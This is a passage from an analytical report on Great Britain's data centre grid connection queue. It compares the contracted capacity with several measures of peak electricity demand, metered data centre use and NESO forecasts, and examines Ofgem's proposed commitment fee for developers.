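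Ofgem's list does not give the capacity each type holds. This would be especially useful to know, because 20 GW held by hyperscalers for their own use would be much better evidence of future demand than 20 GW held by landowners looking for a buyer.

### What a connection contract establishes

A connection contract gives a company the right to take up to a set amount of power at a particular site, provided it meets the contract's conditions. Network companies have to plan for that right, so the 73 GW is a real problem for them however many of the data centres are eventually built.

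The contract does not show that the company intends to build or has a customer of its own, so the total may count one hyperscaler's demand several times. NESO told MPs that it did not expect all of the 59 GW at transmission level to connect. The trade publication The Stack, in *300+ data centres jostle for new UK grid connections*, carried the comment that "nobody in this industry believes all of that is real".

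The contract also doesn't show how much power a finished site will use. According to NESO's evidence, the industry reports that data centres take seven years on average to build up their demand after connecting, and that larger ones may never reach their full connection capacity. So even if every project due by 2030 opens on time, together they will probably draw well below 8.2 GW that year.

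## Metered use: what the 45 GW peak means and what data centres draw now

The February comparisons set contracted capacity, either 50 GW or 125 GW, against actual national peak use of 45 GW. Official figures for Britain's peak range from about 45 GW to about 61 GW, so whether the proposed data centres exceed it depends on the figure chosen. Existing data centres draw about half a gigawatt on average, roughly a quarter of their connected capacity.

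### The 45 GW peak came in January

Ofgem dated the 45 GW to 11 February 2026 and linked to a page of demand forecasts run by Elexon, the company that settles payments between generators and suppliers. The metered figures do not support that date. An appendix to NESO's *Triads 2025/26* lists the half-hour of highest demand for each day from November to February. On 11 February, demand peaked at 38,741 MW in the half-hour ending at 6pm. February's highest figure was 41,227 MW, on the 3rd. The only day that winter to reach 45 GW was Monday 5 January, at 45,004 MW.

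Ofgem may have used a broader measure, transmission system demand, which also counts exports through undersea cables, power that goes into storage, and power stations' own use. These would have had to add several gigawatts that evening, which is possible. Or the forecast may have been too high. Ofgem seems to have dropped the date since then. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), a newsletter article for contractors, reports that Ofgem's July consultation gives the 45 GW as the peak for winter 2025/26. That matches the metered peak almost exactly.

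The mistake does little to weaken the comparison. Ofgem first described 45 GW as the demand on Wednesday 11 February, but it is the highest demand of the winter, which makes it a better figure to compare with. Demand on 11 February was 38.7 GW, and 50 GW is 29% more than that.

### Four measures of one winter's peak

The 45,004 MW figure is net system demand, which NESO uses to identify the "Triads", the three half-hours of highest demand each winter that are at least ten clear days apart. Demand in those half-hours determines what many business customers pay towards the transmission system, but nobody knows which half-hours count until the winter is over. NESO says this encourages customers to avoid using electricity at peak times, so the 45 GW peak already reflects attempts by some of them to lower it.

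"Net" means that the demand figure excludes power from small generators on the distribution networks, such as local wind farms and gas engines, which the industry calls embedded generation. When they supply nearby homes and businesses, less power has to come from the transmission system, so net system demand falls even though electricity use has not.

NESO's control room uses a slightly different measure, national demand, which also excludes what embedded generators supply. It peaked at 47.3 GW on 5 January, according to NESO's *Winter Review and Consultation 2025/26* (2026). NESO does not explain why this is 2.3 GW higher than net system demand on the same day. It is probably because national demand is based on the measured output of power stations, including electricity lost in the high-voltage wires, while the Triads come from billing meters.

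That day fell in a short cold spell in a mostly mild winter. When NESO adjusted for the weather, the winter's highest national demand was 44.2 GW, on 9 January.

The government's figure for the whole UK is higher. Martin's *Chapter 5* of the Digest of UK Energy Statistics puts peak winter demand at 51.5 GW, up 8.8% on "the equivalent figure in 2024". The chapter's text does not date the winter, but it is probably 2025/26, when national demand in Great Britain was at its highest for almost eight years. The 51.5 GW cannot be the Triad measure with Northern Ireland added, because peak net system demand rose by only 1.7%, from 44,245 MW the winter before (NESO, *Triads 2024/25*). Northern Ireland has about 3% of the UK's population and can explain only part of the 4.2 GW gap between 47.3 GW and 51.5 GW. Exports may explain some of the rest, since Great Britain was sending power abroad during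 the peak on 5 January.

The largest figure is the average cold spell peak, which NESO uses to judge whether the country will have enough power stations. It covers underlying demand, meaning all the electricity consumers use, whether it comes from the transmission system or a local generator. To calculate it, NESO simulates 30,000 winters with different weather, finds the peak in each, and takes the median (*Winter Outlook 2025/26*, 2025). Demand therefore has about a 50% chance of exceeding this figure in any given winter.

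The main text of the outlook does not state the peak itself, but it can be worked out. NESO expected a margin of 6.1 GW of spare supply and called this 10.0% of the average cold spell peak:

6.1 GW ÷ 0.100 = 61 GW

Because the two inputs are rounded, the answer could be anywhere from about 60 GW to 62 GW. NESO expected 67 GW of dependable supply, and subtracting the margin also leaves about 61 GW. That remainder has to cover some reserve as well as demand, so the peak itself may be slightly below 61 GW.

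In October 2025, a member of the public asked NESO why its outlook used a peak of around 60 GW when it also said demand would reach 48 GW at most. NESO confirmed in its reply, *Request for Information* (2025), that only the larger figure includes demand met by embedded generation.

For the current winter, NESO's *Winter Watch* (2026) gives a margin of 5.9 GW, or around 9.5%, which implies a peak of about 62 GW.

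### Earlier peaks

Peak net system demand has barely changed in recent winters. According to NESO, it was 44,561 MW in December 2022, within half a gigawatt of the 2026 figure. In the 2000s, however, winter peaks on the transmission system were around 60 GW, so a 50 GW queue would not have exceeded them.

Part of the fall since then reflects lower consumption. Martin reports that industry used less electricity in 2025 than in any year since 1983, and that more efficient lighting and appliances have reduced household use. Another part reflects the growth of embedded generation, which the transmission figures leave out. The 60 GW of the 2000s and today's 61 GW cold spell peak therefore measure different things, and their similarity does not show that consumption has stayed level.

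### Does 50 GW exceed the peak?

The table divides the February figure of 50 GW and the newest queue total of 75.8 GW by each measure. A result above 1 means the contracts exceed the peak.

| Measure of demand | Value | 50 GW divided by it | 75.8 GW divided by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net system demand, 11 February 2026 | 38.7 GW | 1.29 | 1.96 |
| Net system demand, winter peak | 45.0 GW | 1.11 | 1.68 |
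| National demand, winter peak | 47.3 GW | 1.06 | 1.60 |
| UK winter peak in official statistics | 51.5 GW | 0.97 | 1.47 |
| Average cold spell peak, 2025/26 | about 61 GW | 0.82 | 1.24 |

The February claim holds for both measures of what the transmission system had to deliver, which 50 GW exceeds by only 6% to 11%. But 50 GW is slightly below the UK figure and clearly below the cold spell peak, which is the closest of these measures to what people probably imagine when they read about the country's peak electricity use. Journalists who wrote that the data centres could need more than the current peak were reasonably accurate if they meant demand on the grid, but it is wrong to say that 50 GW is more than Britain as a whole consumes at its peak.

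The newest total, 75.8 GW, is larger than every measure in the table, so it exceeds peak demand whichever one is used. It is also about 1.2 times the 62 GW peak expected this winter. Campbell divided it by the 51.5 GW figure and got roughly 150%. If anything, that ratio is slightly too low, because the queue covers only Great Britain while the demand figure covers the whole UK.

The right measure depends on the purpose. Net system demand or national demand is reasonable for the high-voltage network, since the 50 GW consisted of projects that would connect at that level. The cold spell peak is better for judging whether the country has enough power stations, because a new data centre needs electricity whether or not a local wind farm is running.

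None of these ratios compares like with like, though. Peak demand is what everyone used in the same half-hour, whereas the queue total is the sum of each project's separate maximum, which can be much larger. For example, a typical British home has a main fuse of at least 60 amps, which allows about 14 kilowatts. Across roughly 28 million homes, that adds up to nearly 400 GW. The peak for the entire country is only 45 GW because almost nobody uses everything at once. Data centres' demand varies much less than that of homes, since computers run day and night, but they don't all reach their limits together either.

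### What the meters show

The best measurement of existing data centres' electricity use is in *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020 to 2024* (Shah, 2026), an official statistical article published in June. Data centres took 4.5 TWh from the grid in 2024, an average of 0.51 GW and about 2% of the 249.2 TWh that all consumers took. In 2023 they took 4.1 TWh, or 0.47 GW on average. Their consumption rose by 1.3 TWh between 2020 and 2024, which puts the 2020 total at about 3.2 TWh, or 0.36 GW on average.

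Shah started with a government list of co-location data centres, then checked and extended it using operators' websites and industry directories. Shah found further sites by identifying electricity meters whose address and consumption suggested a data centre. Shah then matched meters to sites by hand, because address-matching software often fails for data centres. A large campus can have several entrances, and a meter's address may carry the name of a previous operator. With so few sites, missing one or two large ones would distort the total.

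The study found matching meters for 242 data centres but not for 17 others. Shah expects those 17 and any undiscovered sites to make little difference to the total. In a few shared buildings, the meter also covers ordinary offices, which raises the total slightly. The study deliberately leaves out data centres that organisations such as banks run for their own use, and this is its biggest omission. The true total is therefore higher than 4.5 TWh. The government still labels the figures "in development".

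Estimates depend heavily on the method. NESO had put consumption in 2023 at 7.6 TWh, 85% more than Shah's figure for that year, by taking the capacity of known data centres and assuming how much of it they used. The two estimates may not cover quite the same sites, but a gap that large suggests the sites used much less of their capacity than NESO assumed. An older government series relied on automatic matching and underestimated consumption, finding only 2.6 TWh in England and Wales, where Shah found 4.1 TWh.

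One version of Martin's chapter in the official statistics wrongly gives data centre consumption in 2020 as 1.3 TWh, which would mean that it more than tripled in four years. Consumption actually rose by 1.3 TWh, or 41%, over that period. Anthony at GridteamAI quotes a 2020 figure of 3.2 TWh from the same chapter, so the government appears to have corrected the error.

Data centres use 2% of the country's electricity, but their demand is geographically concentrated. London and the South East account for 77% of it, and the town of Slough, west of London, for 29%. By 2024, data centres used 65% of Slough's grid electricity, twice as much as in 2020. Their use in neighbouring Hillingdon rose fivefold.

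National demand peaked at 45 GW at 5.30pm on 5 January 2026. If data centres were drawing their 2024 average of 0.51 GW at that time, they made up a little over 1% of the peak. The true share was probably slightly higher, because their consumption has been growing. The queue of 75.8 GW is nearly 150 times their 2024 average draw.

### How much of their capacity data centres use

Great Britain had about 2 GW of connected data centre capacity in 2025, according to NESO and government figures cited by Anthony at GridteamAI. The average draw of 0.51 GW in 2024 was about a quarter of that. The ratio is approximate because the two figures cover different years and perhaps different sites.

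The result for London is similar, but it depends on whether Slough is included. New Energy World's *Great Britain moves to expel speculative data centre projects* (2026) puts the capital's active capacity at about 1 GW. Shah's figure of 1.7 TWh for London is equivalent to an average draw of 0.19 GW, or 19% of that capacity. However, the data centre industry often counts Slough as part of the London market, and adding its 1.3 TWh raises the average to 0.34 GW and the share to 34%.

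Measurements from individual sites avoid most of these problems. UK Power Networks, which runs the distribution networks in London, the South East and the East of England, has published half-hourly readings for more than 100 data centres, covering the period since January 2023. Each reading is the power a site draws divided by the maximum its connection allows. The company removes site names and gives only the voltage and probable type of each data centre.

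Computer Weekly's *Data dive* analysed the readings for 96 of these sites up to April 2026. On average they used just over 20% of the capacity they had booked. The 24 smallest, on low-voltage connections, used 18%. The 12 on extra-high-voltage connections, which are the largest and the most like the projects in the queue, used 12%.

If the overall average gives every site equal weight, a server room counts as much as a large campus. Weighting the sites by capacity would probably bring the average below 20%, since the largest sites use the smallest share of their capacity. But there are only 12 of these largest sites, so one that has just opened a new building can pull their average down sharply. UK Power Networks' area also excludes Slough, the country's biggest data centre cluster. The company leaves out sites that showed no use all year, so empty buildings don't explain the low figures.

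An average can also hide short bursts of heavy use, which UK Power Networks captures by publishing each site's highest half-hour separately. The 20% average is a good guide to how much energy a connection will deliver over a year, but not to how large the network must be.

If developers built all 50 GW in the queue and used the same 20% to 26% of it, the sites would draw 10 to 13 GW on average. For 75.8 GW, the range is about 15 to 20 GW. These are rough calculations from contracted capacity, not a forecast, and they assume that large AI sites will use the same share of their capacity as data centres have in the past few years. They may well use more, because AI chips are expensive, which gives owners good reason to keep them busy, and training a large model can occupy thousands of them without a break.

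### Why sites fill slowly

A developer usually reserves enough power for the finished campus but builds the campus in stages. When a stage opens, the available capacity jumps at once, while the load grows only as customers install and test their servers. Computer Weekly's figures show the share of capacity in use at the largest sites dropping suddenly in September and October 2023, which it links to this pattern. The likely cause was new capacity rather than less computing.

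Shah's study has clearer evidence of the same process. Most of Hillingdon's fivefold rise came from data centres that were already operating in 2020. They had opened with far more capacity than they needed and were still filling it years later. This fits the industry's report to NESO that build-up takes seven years on average.

Equipment shortages can slow the process further. In late 2023, buyers waited 36 to 52 weeks for servers with Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip. Operators booked power in advance so that they could switch the servers on when they arrived. That year, large data centre landlords reported record backlogs of space that customers had signed for but were not yet paying for.

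Some capacity will stay unused even in a full data centre. Operators have to allow for the hottest day of the year, when cooling needs the most power. In the heatwaves of summer 2025, power use at the smallest sites rose steeply, which Computer Weekly attributes to older air conditioning that can draw two or three times its normal power above 30°C. In co-location data centres, tenants also tend to reserve more capacity than they expect to use, and the landlord adds a further margin.

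Operators have another reason to book more capacity than they need, which is that it can be hard to get more later. In July 2022 the Greater London Authority warned developers that major schemes in Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow could face delays of up to a decade. An operator that gives up spare capacity in such an area may wait years to get it back.

Computer Weekly's explanations for particular spikes are less reliable than its averages. It links a jump in late March 2026 to operators raising their use before Ofgem could take back idle capacity, and describes 13 March as the deadline for the reform. But 13 March was only the closing date for comments on Ofgem's early paper, and no new rule took effect then. It also links a rise in November 2025 to a particular AI cluster in Surrey, but the sites are anonymous, so the timing is the only evidence.

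### Ireland, where data centres use 23% of electricity

All these low figures describe past use, and Ireland shows how quickly past use can become a poor guide to future demand. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, identifies data centres in much the same way as Shah, by searching for known operators and examining the largest consumers. In 2020, data centres in Ireland and Great Britain used almost the same amount of electricity.

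| Year | Great Britain | Average draw | Ireland | Average draw | Share of Ireland's metered use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.2 TWh | 0.36 GW | 3.0 TWh | 0.34 GW | 11% |
| 2023 | 4.1 TWh | 0.47 GW | 6.3 TWh | 0.72 GW | 21% |
| 2024 | 4.5 TWh | 0.51 GW | 7.0 TWh | 0.79 GW | 22% |
| 2025 | Not yet published | Not yet published | 7.7 TWh | 0.87 GW | 23% |

Data centres' electricity use more than doubled in Ireland in four years, while in Britain it rose by 41%. Data centres accounted for 5% of Ireland's metered electricity use in 2015 and have accounted for about three-quarters of its growth since.

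However, Ireland's 23% share is high in large part because the country is small. If British data centres had used the same amount of electricity as Ireland's did in 2025, they would have taken about 3% of Great Britain's total. Growth in Irish data centres' electricity use has also slowed, from more than 30% a year in 2021 and 2022 to about 10% in each of the last two years.

Irish data centres added about 0.73 GW of average demand between 2015 and 2025. The 40 largest projects in Britain's queue average 0.785 GW of contracted capacity, so a few of them in full use would add more demand than all of Ireland's data centres did in that decade.

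## Forecasts: how much of the demand is expected to appear

Developers in the queue have asked for 75.8 GW, but NESO expects them to build only a small part of it in the next ten years. In its newest forecast, NESO expects Great Britain to have 8.7 GW of connected data centres in 2036, up from 2.0 GW in 2025. That 6.7 GW increase is about 9% of the queue. Anthony at GridteamAI reports these figures from NESO's September 2026 slides and data table, and also quotes NESO's view that the pipeline "is likely to significantly overstate peak data centre demand".

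Timing explains little of the gap. The requests run to 2039, but if NESO's forecast for 2036 is right, developers would have to connect the other 69 GW in the following three years.

### How NESO gets from a queue to a forecast

NESO publishes its projections each summer in the Future Energy Scenarios. Most of the document describes "pathways", which are different routes to net zero emissions by 2050, not predictions. NESO also makes a ten-year forecast, which is closer to a prediction. The pathways and the forecast cover only dedicated data centres, not servers in other commercial buildings.

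In the 2025 edition, NESO explored a range of 3.7 to 6.3 GW of connected capacity in 2030. Its ten-year forecast was 5.2 GW, with consumption of just over 20 TWh a year. In evidence to MPs, NESO named three main uncertainties: how many projects drop out, how much of their capacity the finished sites use, and how quickly their demand builds after they connect.

The published figures give a rough idea of what NESO assumed about the first two. Developers have 8.2 GW scheduled to connect by 2030. Added to the 2.0 GW already connected, that would make 10.2 GW. A total of 5.2 GW leaves room for only 3.2 GW of new capacity, or 39% of what is scheduled, and even the top of NESO's range leaves room for only about half. The rest would have to arrive late or not at all. (NESO made the forecast before Ofgem published the 8.2 GW figure, so this is a comparison and not NESO's own dropout rate.)

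For use, the sum is:

5.2 GW × 8.76 = 45.6 TWh if every site ran at full capacity all year

20 TWh ÷ 45.6 TWh = 44%

NESO therefore expected data centres in 2030 to use about 44% of their connected capacity on average. Existing sites use about a quarter.

Data centres take years to reach full demand, and much of the new capacity will have opened recently. The industry told NESO that they take seven years to fill on average. At that rate, a 70 MW data centre that opens in 2028 and fills evenly will draw only about 20 MW in 2030. A forecast for a year soon after a building boom should therefore show a lot of capacity but much less energy use.

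Besides feedback from the industry, NESO used an innovation project on data centres to understand what capacity to expect in 2030.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

NESO has already cut its forecast of energy use. It now expects data centres to use 5.4 TWh in 2026, rising to 14.6 TWh by 2031 and reaching 23.5 TWh five years after that. The 2031 figure is 27% below the 20 TWh it had previously forecast for 2030.

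NESO had told MPs that the next forecast might show more capacity but less energy, because of new information about how much of their capacity data centres use. It attributed this to signs that data centres could use energy more flexibly. Flexibility seems unlikely to be the whole reason, since a flexible site mostly moves its use to another hour or place.

Better measurement probably explains more of it. The 2025 edition started from 7.6 TWh and 2.4 GW of connected capacity, as quoted in BeBeez's *UK grid operator high uncertainty on data center growth makes forecasting hard*, but Shah's meter readings have since shown much lower use. Metered consumption was 4.5 TWh in 2024. If it kept growing at its latest rate, about 10% a year, it would reach 5.4 TWh in 2026, the starting point of the new forecast.

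NESO's forecast fell almost entirely because it starts from a lower figure, not because NESO has become more cautious about growth. The old forecast had consumption rising to about 2.6 times its starting figure by 2030, and the new one has it rising to 2.7 times between 2026 and 2031.

The older numbers are still in use. Electrical Review's article on this winter's power supplies, *Storage growth helps offset demand rise in NESO winter margin forecast*, gives 5.2 GW and just over 20 TWh for 2030, from NESO's evidence to MPs. Twenty terawatt-hours would be about 8% of the electricity that all consumers took from the grid in 2024, and the newer 14.6 TWh would be about 6%. Both shares would be smaller if total consumption grows.

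It is too early to tell whether NESO's forecasts for 2030 were accurate, and there is little older evidence to judge by. In an earlier paper on data centres, NESO said it had relied heavily on engagement and feedback because no central authority was monitoring the sector. Forecasters who do not know how much electricity data centres use today can be badly wrong about 2030 even if they get the growth rate right.

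Forecasts of total electricity use have a longer record, but Dumitriu (2026) writes in *Build the grid (and make data centres pay for it)* that "every forecast of rising electricity use has turned out to be wrong" and that use has fallen by 16% since 2000. High prices encouraged people to save electricity, heavy industry shrank, and electric cars and heat pumps sold more slowly than hoped. In July 2025, NESO nevertheless raised its projection of total demand in 2035 from 343–379 TWh to 370–408 TWh, according to Energy Central's *UK Electricity Grid Operator Boosts Forecast for Demand Growth*.

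This record is a good reason to distrust any forecast of a surge, but it is weaker evidence about data centres, whose consumption grew by 41% between 2020 and 2024 while industry's fell. That growth was about 9% a year, whereas NESO's new forecast requires about 22% a year from 2026 to 2031. Consumption by Irish data centres grew by about 24% a year from 2020 to 2024, so such growth is possible, but Britain's recent growth rate would have to more than double.

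### Other projections in the same unit

In its UK Compute Roadmap, the government aims for 6 GW of data centre capacity by 2030, which is above NESO's 2025 forecast but within its range. According to National Grid's *Data Centre Impact Study*, the energy and technology secretaries attended a meeting in July 2025 at which the AI Energy Council agreed to forecast trends in AI's energy demand.

The energy 6 GW of data centres would use depends on how much of that capacity they draw on average. Boswall, in *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend*, calculates that growth from 1.6 GW to 6 GW would add 45 TWh a year. That is too high, because the extra 4.4 GW would use only 38.5 TWh even if it ran at full capacity all year. The whole 6 GW would use 45 TWh if it ran at about 86% of capacity. In NESO's newest forecast, data centres use about 31% of their connected capacity in 2036, and at that rate 6 GW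 would use about 16 TWh a year.

Projections for later years are higher and less certain. Ofgem, Innovate UK and Energy Systems Catapult's *Networks Reimagined Basecamp 2026* (2026), a set of slides about the future grid, projects that data centre demand could exceed 50 TWh in 2040. FTI Consulting's *How Datacentres Play a Dynamic Role in the Energy Transition* (2026) charts NESO's four 2025 pathways, which reach 30.3, 51.2, 65.3 and 70.6 TWh in 2050.

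Dividing annual energy in terawatt-hours by 8.76 gives the average draw in gigawatts. For NESO's 2036 forecast, 23.5 ÷ 8.76 = 2.7 GW. The last column compares that average with the cold spell peak of about 62 GW expected this winter.

| Projection | Year | Annual energy | Average draw | Compared with a 62 GW peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered use | 2024 | 4.5 TWh | 0.5 GW | 1% |
| NESO, 2025 forecast | 2030 | 20 TWh | 2.3 GW | 4% |
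| Government target at 31% use | 2030 | 16 TWh | 1.8 GW | 3% |
| Government target at 86% use | 2030 | 45 TWh | 5.1 GW | 8% |
| NESO, 2026 forecast | 2031 | 14.6 TWh | 1.7 GW | 3% |
| NESO, 2026 forecast | 2036 | 23.5 TWh | 2.7 GW | 4% |
| Ofgem, Innovate UK and Energy Systems Catapult | 2040 | over 50 TWh | over 5.7 GW | over 9% |
| NESO, 2025 pathways | 2050 | 30 to 71 TWh | 3.5 to 8.1 GW | 6% to 13% |

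All of these projections are far below today's peak. Data centres could draw more than their average on a cold evening, but not more than their connections allow. Under NESO's newest forecast, that limit is 8.7 GW in 2036, or 14% of this winter's expected peak. They would reach it only if every site ran at its maximum at once.

Ofgem has said that the growth in applications exceeds even the most ambitious forecasts. In NESO's highest pathway, data centres draw an average of 8.1 GW in 2050. If they were then using 31% of their connected capacity, they would need about 26 GW of connections. The queue is already nearly three times that, with connection dates more than a decade before 2050.

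NESO estimates how much demand will connect, not how much developers will apply for. Developers may apply for more sites than they expect to build, so applications can far exceed a forecast without showing that it is too low.

### Could anyone pay for the whole queue?

Ofgem based its £693 billion estimate for the whole queue on an average building cost derived from developers' own estimates:

72,978 MW × £9.5 million = £693 billion

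The cost that Ofgem compares with 23% of a year's GDP would be spread over many years. If it were spread evenly to 2039, it would be about 1.6% of GDP a year, and an economy can invest that much in one industry if investors expect a return.

GDP is also a poor measure of the money available, because it counts what the country produces, while foreign technology companies would pay for many of the largest sites and import much of the equipment. The comparison does give a sense of the scale, and it makes it hard to believe that developers will build everything in the queue, but it doesn't show how much they will build or which projects are weak.

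Announced investment is a better guide to how much will be built. Anthony at GridteamAI cites a government press release from September 2025 that put US technology firms' combined commitments to the UK at £31 billion, including $30 billion from Microsoft over four years. At £9.5 million per MW, £31 billion would pay for about 3.3 GW, less than 5% of the queue. The actual capacity would probably be lower, since the firms will spend some of the money on other things.

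By the same arithmetic, the 6.7 GW that NESO expects by 2036 would cost about £64 billion, or roughly £6 billion a year. The firms' commitments would cover about half. So investors could plausibly finance the capacity NESO forecasts, but the full queue would cost more than ten times as much. If developers' estimates leave out the computers, which a tenant may buy separately, both totals are too low, though their ratio stays the same.

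### Why demand could exceed the forecasts

*Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK*, from the engineering institution IET, cites a suggestion that data centres' energy use could increase up to sixfold in a decade. It adds that AI is likely to amplify this growth as people make more use of trained models. Running trained models, called inference, may already account for up to 80% of AI's computing.

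A sixfold rise can be compared with NESO's forecast only if the starting figure is known. Six times the metered 4.5 TWh is 27 TWh, slightly above the 23.5 TWh that NESO expects in 2036. Six times NESO's old estimate of 7.6 TWh is nearly 46 TWh.

In a response also titled *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026), Energy UK, the trade body for energy companies, refers to projections that data centres could account for 12% of Great Britain's electricity demand by 2050, compared with about 2% today.

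NESO told MPs that AI Growth Zones and grid connection reform could speed up construction and increase the share of projects that succeed. The largest technology companies also have a lot of money to spend. Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026 and Meta up to $145 billion, though neither says how much will go to Britain.

To my mind the likeliest way for NESO's energy forecast to be too low is through heavier use.

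NESO seems to assume that data centres will use about the same share of their capacity in 2036 as they do now. If owners ran their expensive AI chips more heavily, so that the same 6.7 GW of new capacity ran at 60%, data centres would use about 41 TWh in 2036 instead of 23.5 TWh.

### Why demand could fall short

Some critics think even the official figures are too favourable to the industry. Alexander (2026) mapped the sector in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom* and found that much of its present capacity is unused. She argues that government policy rests on industry claims that "don't stand up to scrutiny". Her finding is consistent with the meter readings, and it means existing sites can absorb some of the growth in computing before anyone needs a new one. There could still be a shortage of the large sites that AI companies want.

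Anthony at GridteamAI blames the price of electricity for the small amount built so far. In the second half of 2025, very large business users in the UK paid 21.76p per kilowatt-hour including taxes, the highest of 14 countries and about twice the median of 10.47p. French users paid 6.23p. The government has promised data centres in AI Growth Zones a discount from April 2027, but the largest, in Scotland, is only 2.4p per kilowatt-hour.

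Dumitriu disagrees about how much high energy prices matter. The research group Epoch AI estimates that energy makes up about 7% of the total cost of building and running a large data centre in the US, and Dumitriu puts it at about a fifth at UK prices. That is well below the 30–40% for aluminium smelting, so data centres can bear high prices better than some heavy industry. But a company that can put its servers in France or Ireland will still notice the price difference. High prices are probably a bigger obstacle to AI training, which can happen almost anywhere, than to services that need to be near their users.

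Even financially viable projects take time to build. Ofgem expects the largest to require costly network reinforcement, and developers have to order electrical equipment long before they need it. Access to finance also limits construction, because lenders may want to see a customer and most data centre projects in NESO's survey had none. NESO says sites may take longer than seven years to fill if demand for computing grows more slowly than the industry expects.

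More efficient computing could also reduce demand, as efficient appliances did in homes. It could equally make AI cheaper and increase its use, which is one reason to take NESO's wide range for 2050 seriously. Even if developers connected three times as much as NESO expects by 2036, Great Britain would have about 26 GW of data centres, only roughly a third of what developers have requested.

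## Ofgem's proposed fee and project checks: the modelling and the responses

NESO expects developers to connect less than a tenth of the queue by 2036. In July 2026, Ofgem proposed two measures to make them give up places they will not use. Data centre developers would have to put up a large commitment fee, which they would lose if they dropped out. They would also have to provide evidence at set stages that their projects were moving ahead. Ofgem set no target size for the queue and did not estimate how many gigawatts would leave it.

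### How the commitment fee works

The same formula sets the fee for every project:

fee = capacity in MW × average building cost per MW × a percentage

Ofgem put the average building cost at £9.5 million per MW and asked for views on a percentage between 2.5% and 7.5%. For a 100 MW data centre, that gives:

100 × £9.5 million × 2.5% = £23.75 million

100 × £9.5 million × 7.5% = £71.25 million

The developer would provide security for the full amount when it accepted its connection offer, either as a cash deposit or as a guarantee from a bank or a qualifying company. It would get this back once the site was energised. If it withdrew before then, or lost its contract for breaking the rules, it would forfeit the whole sum. Forfeited money would go towards lowering consumers' transmission charges.

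A developer that cut its request from 100 MW to 60 MW would forfeit the fee on the 40 MW it gave up. A developer that switched from a data centre to something else would forfeit the whole fee. A battery developer that switched to a data centre, as developers of at least 9 GW of projects have done, would have to start providing security.

The fee would apply to data centres of 40 MW or more, which account for 99% of the capacity in the queue. Data centres on the distribution networks would pay only if their connection affects the transmission system, but Ofgem found only five projects above the threshold that this would exempt. A director of every demand project would have to declare whether it was a data centre, and a false declaration would end the contract. Developers would have an incentive to stay below the threshold, since a 40 MW project would need at least £9.5 million of security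 and a 39 MW project would need none. Ofgem said it would watch for a cluster of applications just under 40 MW.

Existing projects would also have to provide security. Developers that had already signed an offer under the reformed process would have three months from the start of the scheme to do so, and those still considering an offer would have two. Projects due to connect within six months would be exempt. Developers could leave before the scheme began without paying the fee, though Ofgem has not decided whether they would get back other cancellation charges.

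The fee would give developers with several sites a reason to leave the queue before the scheme starts. At 2.5%, a developer that holds five 100 MW sites but expects to build on only one would need £119 million of security to keep all five, and would lose £95 million of it when it abandoned the other four. If it dropped those four before the scheme started, it would pay no fee. Across the queue, developers would need roughly £17 billion to £51 billion of security if every project above the threshold stayed.

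The fee seems less suited to developers that ask for more capacity than they need. Ofgem hopes it will encourage them to "right size" their requests, and it probably would before the scheme starts. Afterwards, it would encourage them to keep capacity they don't need. A developer with a 100 MW contract that found it needed only 60 MW would pay between £9.5 million and £28.5 million to hand back the other 40 MW. If it kept the full contract until energisation, it would get all its security back, however little power the site then used.

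### How Ofgem arrived at £9.5 million per MW

The cost figure comes from estimates that developers gave NESO and the distribution companies. Ofgem used one average for all developers because a developer whose fee depended on its own estimate would have a reason to understate it. The table shows the estimates for projects above 50 MW.

| Contracted capacity | Network | Projects | Mean cost per MW | Median cost per MW |
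|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 MW | Transmission | 19 | £12.6 million | £8.8 million |
| 50 to 100 MW | Distribution | 13 | £6.8 million | £6.9 million |
| 100 to 500 MW | Transmission | 111 | £10.3 million | £8.6 million |
| 100 to 500 MW | Distribution | 22 | £6.9 million | £7.7 million |
| 500 MW or more | Transmission | 19 | £7.5 million | £5.9 million |

Ofgem removed outliers and left out small projects, which cost much more per MW. Weighting the means in the table by number of projects gives about £9.6 million, so Ofgem's figure is a fair summary of what developers reported.

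A flat rate is less fair to the largest projects, which cost less to build per MW. For a site of 500 MW or more with the mean cost in the table, a fee set at 2.5% to 7.5% of the overall average would be 3.2% to 9.6% of its own cost. Ofgem noted this but kept a single rate, partly because it had estimates from only 19 such projects and partly because developers might split or restructure projects to reach a lower rate. Forty projects of this size hold 43% of the queue's capacity, so the fee would take the largest share of project cost from the contracts that add most to the total. That may help to clear the queue, though Ofgem did not give it as a reason.

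### Four designs and their scores

Ofgem had asked about the principle of a fee in February. Of the 120 respondents, 76 supported one, 14 opposed it and 30 gave no view. Ofgem identified 40 respondents as data centre developers, and 28 of them were in favour, a slightly higher share than among all respondents. The size of the fee was unknown, though, and a few respondents said they needed example figures before they could take a firm view.

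Ofgem dropped one of the four designs, the non-returnable fee, in June because a developer that had already paid it would have less reason to make progress or leave. In July it scored the other three from zero to five against four objectives.

| Design | Respondents in favour | Deters weak projects | Encourages early exit | Encourages progress | Simple to run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
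| 1A: returned in one sum | 18 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 1B: returned in stages | 31 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| 2: rises over time | 36 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| 3: never returned | 5 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

Some respondents backed more than one design. Ofgem chose 1A, the least popular of the three it scored.

Without the simplicity column, all three designs score 11, so Ofgem's ranking depends entirely on how easy each one is to run. The scores don't show that a single lump sum is better at clearing the queue. Ofgem added simplicity as an objective after the February consultation, in response to comments. It is a reasonable objective, because under 1B somebody would have to recalculate the security each time one of several hundred projects passed a milestone.

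Ofgem acknowledges that the lump sum also has a weakness. It makes developers think hard about their projects only once, when they have to find the money. A developer that later doubts its project would lose the full amount by leaving, so it may prefer to stay and hope the project succeeds. Under design 2, which resembles an existing fee for generators, the developer would face the same decision again each time the sum rose.

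### The effect on a viable project's returns

To check whether the fee would harm good projects, Ofgem modelled a hypothetical 100 MW data centre with three possible connection dates. It calculated the project's internal rate of return, the yearly return on the money invested, and its net present value, what its future profits are worth today minus its costs. Ofgem discounted future money at 10.95% a year, the average cost of capital that developers had reported.

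| Connection year | No fee | Fee at 2.5% | Fee at 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
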